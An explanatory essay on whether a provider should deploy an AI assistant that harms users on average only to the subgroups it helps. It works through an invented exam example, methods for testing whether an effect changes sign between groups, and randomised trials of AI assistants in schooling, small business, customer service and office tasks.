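# Deciding which users an AI system should serve when its average effect is harmful

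## The question and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers questions, explains material or does parts of a task for its user. To find out whether an assistant helps its users, researchers run randomised trials, in which they give access to people chosen at random and compare their results with those of people without access. The main result is usually the average difference that access made. Sometimes that average is negative, as in the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026).

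An assistant that does harm on average may still benefit some users. Selective deployment means keeping the assistant for those users and withholding it from everyone else. Doctors do something similar when they reserve a drug for patients with a particular trait, and statisticians have studied the general problem under names such as individualised treatment rules and policy learning. A review of AI tools at work, *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), argues that organisations which plan on average gains, without modelling who benefits, will invest too much in low-yield deployments and too little in well-targeted ones. It is harder to tell whether targeting can also make an assistant that does harm on average worth deploying, and a small invented case shows what the answer depends on.

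### An invented case

Suppose 1,000 people are preparing for an exam marked out of 100. A provider can give each of them an AI assistant to practise with, but they all sit the exam without it. Practising with the assistant lowers the marks of 700 people (the losers) by 3 points each and raises the marks of the other 300 (the gainers) by 4 points each. If everyone gets access, the losers lose 2,100 points in total and the gainers gain 1,200, for a net change of −900 points, or −0.9 per person.

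If the provider serves only the 300 people who gain, the total is +1,200 points, or an average of +1.2 across all 1,000 people. The average has to include the 700 who get nothing, because the provider is choosing between policies for the same population. Serving nobody gives 0.

A real provider has no list of the gainers, so it would have to guess who they are from something it knows about people, such as their marks on a short test beforehand, and it would get some of them wrong. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of the gainers and 80% of the losers. Then 240 gainers get the assistant, but so do 140 losers, and the total is 960 − 420 = 540 points, or +0.54 per head. This is less than half of the possible benefit.

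If the provider still recognises 80% of the gainers but gets worse at recognising the losers, the yield keeps falling. It reaches zero when the provider misses 320 of the 700 losers and recognises only 380, or about 54%. Below that rate, selective deployment does net harm.

| Who gets access | Gainers served | Losers served | Points per head of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 | 700 | −0.9 |
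| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of the users, at random | 150 | 350 | −0.45 |
| Exactly the gainers | 300 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 80% of gainers and 80% of losers recognised | 240 | 140 | +0.54 |
| 80% of gainers and 54% of losers recognised | 240 | 320 | 0 |

Wrongly serving 1% of losers does more harm than missing 1% of gainers, because there are more losers. The first loses 21 points (7 people at 3 points each) and the second loses 12 (3 people at 4 points each). The provider does net good only if gainers make up more than three-sevenths of the people served, about 43%. Gainers are 30% of the population, so a weak guess about who will gain is not enough.

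### What a trial can measure

So far the case has assumed knowledge of what access does to each person, which nobody has. Wager, in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), sets the problem out in terms of potential outcomes. Each person has two: Y(1), the mark they would get with access, and Y(0), the mark they would get without it. The difference Y(1) − Y(0) is the individual effect. Only one of the two marks ever comes about, so no one can observe an individual effect directly. (The definition also assumes that one person's mark does not depend on whether other people have access. Friends who study together could easily break that assumption.)

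Random assignment avoids the difficulty for averages. It makes the groups with and without access alike in ability, motivation and everything else, apart from chance differences. The difference between their mean marks is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over the population. In the invented case, people without access might average 60 and people with access 59.1, a difference of −0.9. But the difference would also be −0.9 if every user lost 0.9 points, and then there would be no one to select.

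The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely individual marks scatter around their mean. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that when marks follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie within two SDs of the mean. The standard error measures how much an estimate, such as a difference between two means, would vary by luck if researchers repeated the whole study many times. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

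Suppose the SD of the marks is 10 points and a trial puts 2,000 people in each group. The standard error of the difference is √(10²/2,000 + 10²/2,000), or about 0.32 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from −1.5 to −0.3. Over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that this 95% is not a property of any single interval. With only 500 people in each group, the interval would run from −2.2 to +0.4, and the researchers could not rule out that the assistant was harmless on average.

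Researchers often divide an effect by the SD to compare results from different exams. In an example from *Effect size*, a difference of 5 points on a scale with an SD of 10 is half an SD. With the same SD, the −0.9 points in the invented case would be −0.09 SD.

The false-positive rate is how often a statistical test shows an effect when there is none. Researchers conventionally set it at 5% before they see the data. That rate applies to a single test, and the chance of at least one false positive grows with each additional group they test.

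Analysts estimate the effect on a particular kind of user by making the same comparison within a group of people who share some trait. The result is the conditional effect, written τ(x), where x stands for the traits. For example, the provider's short test, which recognised 80% of gainers and 80% of losers, picks out 380 people, of whom 240 are gainers and 140 are losers. The average effect is +1.4 points in this favourable group and −2.3 among the remaining 620 people. These are still averages, and the 140 losers in the favourable group would do worse with the assistant. The estimate for a group is also less precise than the one for the whole population. In the trial of 4,000, about 1,520 people would fall into the favourable group, and the 95% interval for their effect would run from +0.4 to +2.4.

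The trait has to be a baseline trait, meaning one known before the user gets access, so that access can't have changed it. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a methods guide for experimenters, warns that grouping people by something the treatment may have altered can bias the estimates. How someone uses an AI assistant is not a baseline trait, because a provider can't see it before they have access. Grouping users this way is still tempting, because use seems to be related to outcomes. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several recent trials and finds that results repeatedly track how people used the assistant, for example whether they asked it for explanations or for finished text.

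### What a rule is worth

A targeting rule decides from baseline traits who gets access. In symbols it is a function π, with π(x) = 1 if people with traits x get the assistant and π(x) = 0 if they do not. Everyone starts from the mark they would get without access, and the people whom the provider serves add their individual effect to it. Averaging over the population gives an identity that Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, uses as the starting point for deriving good rules:

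E[Y(π(X))] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X)τ(X)]

The term E[Y(0)] is the average mark with no deployment. The rule adds E[π(X)τ(X)], which is its value relative to no deployment. The online textbook chapter *Policy Evaluation I* reaches the same quantity by splitting the population into people the rule serves and people it does not. The effect on the second group is zero, since they would have had no access either way, so the rule's value is the average effect in the served group times that group's share of the population. In the invented case this is 1.42 × 0.38, which gives the same +0.54 as before.

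If τ(x) were known and treatment cost C per person, the best rule would be to serve exactly those people whose τ(x) exceeds C, as Wager states. For example, if a licence cost as much as the provider thinks 1.5 exam points are worth, the best rule would serve no one, because even the favourable group's effect is only +1.4 points.

*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) defines the gain from personalising as the average outcome under the best rule minus the average outcome under the best single option for everybody. When an assistant's average effect is negative, the best single option is to serve no one, so the right benchmark is zero. Zero would be the wrong benchmark if the average effect were positive, because the best single option would then be to serve everyone.

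A common alternative is to compare a rule with giving the same number of people access at random, but this is too low a standard for a harmful assistant. The rule in the last row of the table serves 560 people and yields 0, while serving 560 people at random would yield about −0.50. The rule looks half a point better than chance, yet it is no better than switching the assistant off. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, base their main measure on the random comparison but make an exception for treatments that harm on average, where the best random rule is to treat no one.

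A rule estimated from real data can bring very little benefit by this standard. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk scores for an arrested person. They estimated the best rule for when to show the scores. For predicting new crimes, the rule withheld the scores in the vast majority of cases and cut the rate of wrong decisions by 0.01 compared with never showing them.

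### The argument for selective deployment

The argument's conclusion is that if an assistant is harmful on average, its provider should give it to the users who gain from it and to nobody else. The argument needs six premises to reach this conclusion.

1. Effects change sign. Since the average is negative, some users certainly lose, and the open question is whether any group gains. It is not enough that effects differ. If the 300 gainers lost half a point each instead of gaining 4, effects would still vary a great deal and the best policy would be to serve nobody. Li and Brunskill give a medical example in which variation may not be worth acting on. In a trial of a drug, a psychotherapy and the two combined for chronic depression, they found no evidence that matching patients to treatments beat the best single treatment. An earlier analysis of the same trial, with 50 baseline traits to choose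 from, had arrived at a rule that gave everybody the combination.

2. The difference can be recognised before access. Gainers who look just like losers are of no use to a provider. A simulation in *RAISE* (2026) isolates the point. The simulated users differ in how much they benefit, and in one version their recorded traits are shuffled between them, so that the benefits stay the same but the traits no longer predict them. Unshuffled traits added about 0.106 units to the gain from selecting users. When every user benefited equally, they added nothing detectable. Some informative traits will also be off limits, because the law protects them or because users could fake them to get access.

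3. The gainers can be found from data. A useful trait may exist without anyone being able to pick it out of a trial of realistic size. Imai splits the error in predicting an individual effect into two parts. One is the variation left among people who share the same traits, which more data cannot remove, and the other is the error in estimating τ(x), which more data can. In theory a personalised rule never does worse than one policy for all. In practice it may, as Li and Brunskill point out, because learning what is best for each subgroup generally takes far more data than learning what is best overall.

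4. Their benefit can be confirmed. An analyst who searches many groups and keeps the one with the highest estimate will tend to keep a group that was partly lucky. Someone then has to show that the group gains in data that played no part in choosing it.

5. The benefit persists in real use. Users change, and so do assistants. There is also a practical snag, which Wager notes for targeting rules in general: once a provider simply follows the rule, chance no longer decides who gets access, and the comparison that revealed the effect is gone. A provider could serve a group that had stopped gaining and have no direct way to tell.

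6. Selective access is permissible and better than the alternatives. At 80% accuracy the provider in the invented case turns away 60 people whom the assistant would have helped and serves 140 whom it harms, and it would have to justify both. Serving nobody is one alternative. Another is to change the assistant. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better exam results among 7,200 students when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. A redesign that raised everyone's mark by as little as 0.6 points would beat the +0.54 of the selective rule, and the provider would not have to turn anyone away.

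## What trials of AI assistants show about who is helped and who is harmed

A few trials of AI assistants are relevant to the first premise, that an assistant can help some users and harm others, because they estimate effects separately for different groups. The trials cover school maths, small businesses, customer service and office work, and their results differ on which users gain.

### Average harm in maths lessons

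*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. In the autumn of 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, so pupils who had understood the practice should have done well.

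The classes differed only in what pupils could use while practising. Control classes had their textbook and notes. A second set had GPT Base, a chat tool much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions to give hints and never the full solution. Its instructions also contained the correct answers and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three conditions at random, within the limits of the timetable.

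Both tools helped while pupils had them. On a scale from 0 to 1, control classes averaged 0.28 on the practice problems. GPT Base raised this by 0.137 (48%) and GPT Tutor by 0.361 (127%). In the exam, where nobody had AI, the GPT Base classes scored 0.054 (17%) below the control average of 0.321. The 95% interval for this difference is roughly −0.10 to −0.01, and the loss is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The GPT Tutor classes scored 0.004 below the control classes, so the hints did almost no harm but brought no gain.

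Pupils seem to have mostly copied GPT Base's answers, as the researchers conclude. When the researchers asked it each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered pupils' practice marks but did no detectable further harm to their marks on the matching exam problems. If pupils had been studying its explanations, the faulty ones should have misled them in the exam too.

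Stronger pupils neither escaped the harm nor gained, though one might expect them to copy less. Pupils with below-median grades the year before lost 0.042 in the exam, and those above the median lost about 0.068. The standard error of that difference is almost as large as the difference, so it may well be due to chance. Bastani and colleagues had also registered two other comparisons in advance, and the estimates were negative for every group in those too. Pupils without a private tutor lost 0.065, and those with one lost about 0.048. Pupils who studied less at home lost 0.068, and those who studied more lost about 0.040.

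The researchers had also planned to compare pupils by their earlier experience with generative AI, but they dropped this comparison. Pupils filled in the background survey at various points during the term, when some had already gained such experience by taking part in the trial, so it could no longer be treated as a baseline trait.

Who appears to benefit also depends on the outcome measured. During practice, GPT Base helped the weaker pupils more (0.178, against 0.101 for the stronger ones). A school that looked only at practice marks might have chosen to serve the weaker pupils, although they too seem to have done worse in the exam. The school could not have relied on the pupils' own judgement either, since those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the others.

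These results give a provider of GPT Base no group of pupils to select, but they do not prove that nobody gained. For pupils with below-median grades, the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.01, so any average gain across that half was probably very small, but the interval does not measure the effect on smaller groups within it. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, also notes that the trial covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still a novelty, and measured only short-term results.

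### Gains and losses among Kenyan businesses

The best evidence that one assistant can help some users and harm others comes from a trial in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements, surveyed them three times, and then gave 322 of them access to a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions suited to a Kenyan business with little money to spend.

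The other 318 owners got links to standard business-training guides. Earlier research had found that such guides rarely change anything, so they served as a kind of placebo, making it less likely that owners with the adviser would report better results merely because researchers had given them something. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guides when describing changes to their business. The main outcome was an index of weekly and monthly revenue and profit, which the owners reported in four surveys over about two months, and 97% of them completed all four.

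On average, access to the Kenyan adviser made no detectable difference, so this is not a case of an assistant that harms its users on average. The working paper's estimate is +0.05 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.16, or −0.01 SD when the researchers capped extreme values more tightly. Serving everybody and serving nobody were about equally good, but serving only some of the owners might have been better than either.

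The researchers split the owners at the median of their earlier business performance. According to the version in the journal *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". The gap between the two effects was more than 0.20 SD. (The 2024 working paper had put it at 0.27 SD and the low performers' loss at about 8%.)

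The researchers had registered earlier performance, gender and regular use of ChatGPT in advance as moderators, meaning traits that might change the effect. For each, they computed a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the trait made no difference to the effect. To correct for running three tests, they multiplied the smallest p-value by 3 and the next by 1.5, and left the largest unchanged.

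| Trait | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier business performance | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gender | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Regular use of ChatGPT | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Only earlier performance passes the usual 5% threshold for a difference in effect between the two halves. That result is fairly credible because the researchers named the trait beforehand and tested few others. But a provider also needs to know whether the upper half gained at all. Otis and colleagues report a corrected p-value of 0.02 for the low performers' loss and 0.09 for the high performers' gain, so the harm is fairly well established and the benefit is less so. The gain is harder to estimate partly because a few businesses earn far more than the rest, which makes averages among high performers noisy. The working paper does show that the adviser shifted most of the distribution in each half, so a few extreme cases are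 unlikely to have produced the pattern.

The working paper also took a less restrictive approach, using machine learning to predict each owner's effect from many baseline traits. It then compared owners with and without access, separately for those with above-median and below-median predictions. Owners with low predictions lost 0.269 SD (95% interval −0.427 to −0.116), while those with high predictions gained 0.347 SD (0.144 to 0.555). Both intervals exclude zero, which makes this the study's strongest statistical evidence that the effect changes sign. High performers were 33.8 percentage points more common in the group that gained. Because the two groups were equal in size, about a third of the group that gained were low performers, so earlier performance is at best a rough guide to who gains.

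Relying heavily on this split would be a mistake. The contents list of the published appendix has no section on it, and a provider would need the whole prediction model to act on it, whereas past revenue and profit are easy to ask about.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues found little sign in the message logs that the same adviser helped some businesses and hurt others because successful owners asked better questions. High and low performers sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. The researchers trained a program to tell the two groups apart by their questions, but it was right 49.2% of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the more common group. It did no better with the adviser's answers.

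Low and high performers used the advice differently. Among low performers, access raised the share who mentioned discounts or advertising when describing changes to their business from 41% to about 53%. If lower prices and more advertising fail to bring in enough customers, profit falls. High performers showed no such increase. They were much more likely to describe changes they had worked out with the adviser, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. In a Columbia Business School account of the study, David Holtz, one of the researchers, says expertise complements AI access because users have to tell the useful suggestions from the rest.

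This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. They had registered seven possible mechanisms in advance, including better management practices and better use of time, and none showed a clear effect after correction for multiple tests. Even if the explanation is right, an owner's choice of suggestions can't be observed before the owner uses the assistant, so a targeting rule would need a proxy for good judgement that can be measured beforehand. Earlier performance may be an adequate proxy for small businesses in Kenya, but it is not clear that it would be elsewhere.

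### Trials where the less skilled gained more

The pattern seems to be reversed in customer service. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial at the Chinese company Alibaba with 5,940 human customer-service agents, all with less than a year in the job. They answer customers by text chat, often several at a time. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution, which the agent could send, edit or ignore.

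The average effect was positive but small. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 on a scale from 1 to 5, and agents identified problems about 8% faster. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their ratings before the trial. Access raised ratings by 0.812 points in the lowest fifth, 0.185 in the second and 0.076 in the third. It made no detectable difference in the fourth, and it lowered ratings by 0.283 in the highest. Taken at face value, these results show that the weakest agents gained and the strongest lost, the reverse of the pattern in Kenya.

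This result may partly reflect regression to the mean. Customers rated only about 15% of chats, so some agents will have landed in the lowest fifth partly through bad luck. Their ratings would tend to recover with or without AI, just as the ratings of lucky agents in the highest fifth would tend to fall. Researchers usually correct for this by comparing agents with and without access to AI in the same fifth, since both groups' ratings will drift in the same way. The Kenyan study made this comparison within each half. The statistical model for Alibaba accounts for fixed differences between agents and for changes from day to day, but the table of results lists no term for drift within a fifth.

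Among agents with access to the assistant, average ratings in the lowest fifth rose from 2.18 before the trial to 2.98 during it. This increase of 0.80 is very close to the estimated effect of +0.81. In the highest fifth, average ratings fell from 4.01 to 3.85. It is hard to say how much of either change the assistant caused without the corresponding figures for agents who had no access.

Other outcomes are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers did not sort agents by them. In the highest fifth, access raised the share of customers who came back with the same issue by 0.9 percentage points. Using the assistant also made these agents about 9% slower to reply over the whole chat, mostly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues think it disrupted how the agents handled several conversations at once. These results are some evidence of real harm among the best agents. But the share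 of returning customers did not detectably fall in any other fifth, so by that measure the assistant slightly harmed the top fifth and did not clearly help any other.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) compared people by schooling instead of job performance. In the experiment, 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 answered an email from an imaginary boss by diagnosing a business's problem and proposing a solution. A random subset had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The assistant raised the scores of less educated people by 1.242 SD and those of more educated people by 0.834 SD, which shrank the gap between the two groups from 0.548 SD to 0.139 SD.

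Everyone then answered further questions without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who had not, unlike the Turkish pupils and the participants in the persistence experiments mentioned earlier. Less educated people who had used it kept a modest advantage of 0.171 SD over similar people who had never had it. Cruces and colleagues do not treat the follow-up as a general test of learning, because it came immediately after the task and asked about the same business problem.

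Both groups gained a great deal here, though by different amounts, so a provider would have no reason to withhold the assistant from either. Cruces and colleagues review several older results with the same pattern. Among 758 management consultants, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. In a rollout to 5,172 customer-support agents, novices and less skilled agents resolved about a third more issues per hour, while the most experienced barely changed. Cruces and colleagues also list studies in which more able people gained more, including one of a university debating competition.

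### Why the same trait points both ways

Otis and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains much of the disagreement. In a narrow task, most of an assistant's suggestions may be good, so a weak worker can improve simply by accepting them. Running a business is more open-ended. The assistant offers both good and bad ideas and the owner has to choose among them, so the owners who most need help are also the most likely to choose badly.

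This fits the results fairly well, though nobody designed these trials to test it, and they differ in how they measured skill and outcomes. "Skill" means past revenue and profit in Kenya, customer ratings at Alibaba and years of education in Argentina. The Alibaba trial included only new agents, so its top fifth are promising beginners. The exam in Turkey measured what pupils could do after losing the AI, while the main results in the other three trials measured what people achieved with it. An assistant could easily improve people's results while they have it and worsen them once it is gone, as GPT Base did.

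A provider cannot assume that a rule of serving the more skilled users will carry over from one product to another. If both sets of estimates were right, a company that applied this rule from the Kenyan results to Alibaba's agents would give the assistant to the people it harms and withhold it from those who gain most.

### A trial without a chatbot-free group

Many people also use chatbots for company, which raises concerns about loneliness and dependence. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any topic).

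Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, because everyone in it had a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. For the same reason, the trial can't show which users gain or lose from access. People who were lonely at the start tended to be lonely at the end, but we can't know whether the chatbot helped them without comparing them to similar people who had no chatbot.

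In the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This doesn't establish that the chatbot harms heavy users but not light ones, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more. Daily use is also not a baseline trait, since it can only be measured after people start using the chatbot.

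Random assignment does allow a comparison between versions of the chatbot. After adjusting for time spent, people with either voice version were slightly less lonely than those who typed. But the version affected how long people used the chatbot, from 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Because time spent is not a baseline trait, adjusting for it makes even these differences less certain than random assignment might suggest. A tenth group without a chatbot would have allowed an estimate of the effect of access, both overall and for people who began the month lonely.

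### How strong the evidence for a change of sign is

The four trials that had a comparison group without AI give these estimates for less and more skilled users:

| Trial and outcome | Average effect | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base: exam without AI, 0 to 1 | −0.054 | −0.042 | −0.068 |
| Otis and colleagues: revenue and profit | None detected | Nearly −10% | Possibly over +15% |
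| Ni and colleagues: customer rating, 1 to 5 | +0.042 | +0.812 (lowest fifth) | −0.283 (highest fifth) |
| Cruces and colleagues: task score, in SD | Positive | +1.242 | +0.834 |

None of these trials found an assistant that does harm on average but helps a recognisable group, which the argument for selective deployment depends on. In the Turkish trial, the assistant did harm on average, and every group the researchers examined did worse. In Argentina, both groups gained.

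The Kenya and Alibaba trials are the remaining candidates for a change of sign, which requires a real gain in one group and a real loss in another. The evidence for this is only as strong as the evidence for whichever effect is less well supported. In Kenya, that is the high performers' gain, which has a corrected p-value of 0.09. The machine-learning split strengthens the case somewhat, but it uses the same 640 people, so it isn't a second trial. The Alibaba sample is much larger, but regression to the mean could explain a good part of the pattern in ratings.

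The Kenyan adviser probably helped some owners and harmed others, and other assistants could plausibly do the same. There is much stronger evidence that effects differ in size between groups of users. But a provider whose assistant does harm on average should not assume that some group benefits, because in the one trial here with that result, the researchers checked the obvious groups and found none that did.

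## Effects that change sign, and harm hidden inside a group average

The first premise requires effects that differ in sign, not only in size. Suppose half of the students are strong and half are weak, and that with an assistant the strong students lose 0.3 points and the weak students lose 1.5. The average effect is −0.9 points, and serving only the strong students would still lower the population average by 0.15 points. If the strong students instead gained 1 point and the weak students lost 2.8, the average effect would again be −0.9, but serving only the strong students would raise the population average by 0.5 points.

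Statisticians call it a quantitative interaction when an effect differs between groups only in size, and a qualitative interaction when it changes sign, as *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) explains for trials in education. When the average effect is harmful, choosing which users to serve can produce a net benefit only if the effect changes sign, because a rule's value, E[π(X)τ(X)], can't rise above zero if τ(x) is zero or negative for every kind of user.

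Differences in the size of the effect matter for other decisions. If an assistant helps everyone but the provider can't afford a licence for each person, the provider should start with the users who have the largest conditional effects. Dawid and Senn (2023) give this rule for scarce medicines in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, and add that nobody with a negative conditional effect should be given the medicine.

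Whether an effect differs in size between groups can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or relative to the starting rate. If the pass rate falls from 80% to 70% in one group and from 20% to 10% in another, both groups lose on either scale. Each loses 10 percentage points, but that is one eighth of the first group's starting rate and half of the second's.

### Testing for a change of sign

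Estimated effects in two separate groups can differ in sign by chance, and would do so about half the time if an assistant had no effect on anybody. Gail and Simon developed the most widely used test for a change of sign in *Testing for qualitative interactions between treatment effects and patient subsets* (1985). Its null hypothesis, the claim that researchers try to reject, is that no two groups have true effects of opposite sign.

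*Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) describes the test for two groups. Researchers divide each group's estimated effect by its standard error. If the two ratios have the same sign, the test statistic is zero and there is no evidence of a change in sign. If they have opposite signs, the statistic is the smaller of the two squared ratios. The p-value is half the probability that a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds this statistic, which equals the one-sided p-value of the less certain effect. Researchers must therefore establish both a gain and a loss, and in the Kenyan trial the evidence for the gain was weaker.

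The invented trial of 4,000 people shows how much data it takes to conclude that an effect changes sign. The favourable group gained 1.42 points with a standard error of 0.51, a ratio of 2.8. Everyone else lost 2.32 points with a standard error of 0.40, a ratio of −5.8. The ratio closer to zero gives a p-value of about 0.003, so the researchers can conclude that the sign changes. With only 1,000 people, both standard errors would double and the p-value would be about 0.08. The researchers would still have good evidence of the harm, but not of the benefit.

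With more than two groups, researchers add up the squared ratios of the groups that seem to gain, do the same for those that seem to lose, and take the smaller total, which has to pass a threshold that rises with the number of groups. The test is a standard option in statistical software. For example, SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* offers it for yes-or-no outcomes, using the difference between the two rates in each group.

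The test is cautious because it has to limit false positives to 5% even in the worst case, where an assistant badly harms one group and has no effect on the other. If the assistant affects neither group, a false positive requires two misleading estimates in opposite directions, which happens only about 0.5% of the time. Because of this caution, researchers will miss some real changes of sign. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports that Gail and Simon's test gives a p-value of 0.088 on the data in their own paper, while a later test by Zhao and colleagues gives 0.040. In a borderline case, the result can depend on the test, so researchers should choose one before they see the data.

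A provider might also want to keep offering an assistant to people it neither helps nor harms, perhaps because they enjoy using it. This is harder to support, because no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. Hudson and Shojaie point out that the equivalent test for "an effect in one group and none in the other" can never reject its null hypothesis, however large the trial. They suggest testing instead whether one effect is many times larger than the other.

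### Testing whether a rule beats the best single option

Gail and Simon's test needs groups that researchers have defined beforehand. The test that Li and Brunskill published in July 2026 can handle many traits at once, and more than two options. It estimates the gain from personalising, the best rule's value minus that of the best single option for everybody:

ψ = max over rules π of E[Y(π(X))] − max over single options a of E[Y(a)]

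When an assistant does harm on average, the best single option is not to deploy it, so ψ is the largest value of E[π(X)τ(X)] that any available rule can reach. In the invented case, with the short test as the only trait, ψ is 0.54 points.

Researchers have to learn the best rule from the data, and generally the best single option too. If they choose a rule because it did well and then measure its value on the same people, their estimate will tend to be too high. Li and Brunskill prove that the estimate for a chosen option is still biased upwards if researchers choose more cautiously, by picking the option with the best lower confidence limit instead of the best average.

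They avoid this by giving different parts of the data different jobs:

1. Shuffle the data and divide them into six parts.
2. Set one part aside, and use three of the others to learn a rule and the best single option.
3. Use the remaining two parts to model what outcome each person would have under each option, and how likely each person was to receive it.
4. For each person in the part set aside, subtract the predicted outcome under the single option from the predicted outcome under the rule. Then use the real outcomes of people who happened to receive those options to correct errors in the predictions.
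5. Rotate the jobs until every part has been the one set aside, and average the results.
6. Reshuffle, repeat the whole procedure many times and average again. The final standard error includes the variation between shuffles.

If the final estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, the researchers conclude that personalising is beneficial. People for whom the rule and the single option agree add nothing to the estimate. When the assistant is harmful on average, these are the people the rule would not serve, so the whole estimate comes from the people it would serve.

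Li and Brunskill first tried the test on data they had altered to ensure that a benefit existed. Job Corps is an American training programme for low-income young people, and earlier research had found that it helped most participants but possibly not those aged 18 to 19. The researchers exaggerated this pattern in the records of 10,214 people by adding $30 a week to the wages of 18- and 19-year-olds who had not received the training and subtracting $5 from the wages of those who had. The test then estimated that choosing by age was worth about $10 a week per person, 3.6 times its standard error. A simpler method, which learns the rule on a random half of the data and tests it on the other, missed the benefit in 11% of random splits.

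In the depression trial, where the new test found no evidence that matching patients to treatments helped, the simpler method found a significant benefit in 8% of random splits, and a method based on Imai and Li's earlier work did so in 7%. These were probably false alarms, since two previous analyses had also given no reason to expect a benefit. Because every split used the same patients, the 8% measures how often the choice of split alone would have produced a positive finding, which is different from a false-positive rate in the usual sense. An analyst who tried ten random splits and reported the most favourable would have had a 57% chance of reporting a significant benefit.

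The online-course data came from a much larger trial, with 199,517 participants in 247 courses. Typically only about 10% of people finish such courses, and the trial tested short exercises meant to raise that figure, such as asking people to plan their study. Li and Brunskill estimated that matching exercises to people would raise completion by 0.18 ± 0.26 percentage points, which is not significant. If 0.26 is a standard error, as their job-training figures imply, the true gain could be as high as about 0.7 points. The two other methods indicated a benefit in 5% and 11% of splits.

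The only unaltered data in which the new test found a benefit were people's ratings of jokes. Unsurprisingly, people find different jokes funny, but a provider shouldn't assume that an assistant's effects vary in the same way.

A negative result from this test applies only to the traits and kinds of rule that the researchers allowed, so a better trait could still reveal a group that gains. The protection against false positives also assumes that a single option is clearly best. That assumption fails when gains and losses cancel out, as they may nearly have done in Kenya, but it holds for an assistant that clearly does harm on average. Each round of the test also produces a slightly different rule, so a provider with a positive result still has to settle on a final rule to deploy, and the test will not have measured that rule's value.

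### Harm inside a group that gains

In the invented case, the favourable group gains 1.4 points on average, although the assistant lowers the marks of 140 of the group's 380 members. No trial could have counted those 140 people, because nobody can observe the assistant's effect on an individual.

A trial can still put limits on the number. Suppose 60% of a group pass an exam without the assistant and 65% pass with it. Each person is one of four types, and the trial fixes only some of the totals. Those who pass either way and those who pass only without the assistant must add up to 60%. Those who pass either way and those who pass only with it must add up to 65%. Very different groups fit these figures:

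| | Pass either way | Pass only with it (helped) | Pass only without it (harmed) | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least possible harm | 60% | 5% | 0% | 35% |
| The two outcomes are unrelated | 39% | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| Most possible harm | 25% | 40% | 35% | 0% |

The assistant harms at most 35% of the group, because everyone it harms fails with it and only 35% do. So with a gain of 5 points, the assistant could be harming nobody, or as much as 35% of the group.

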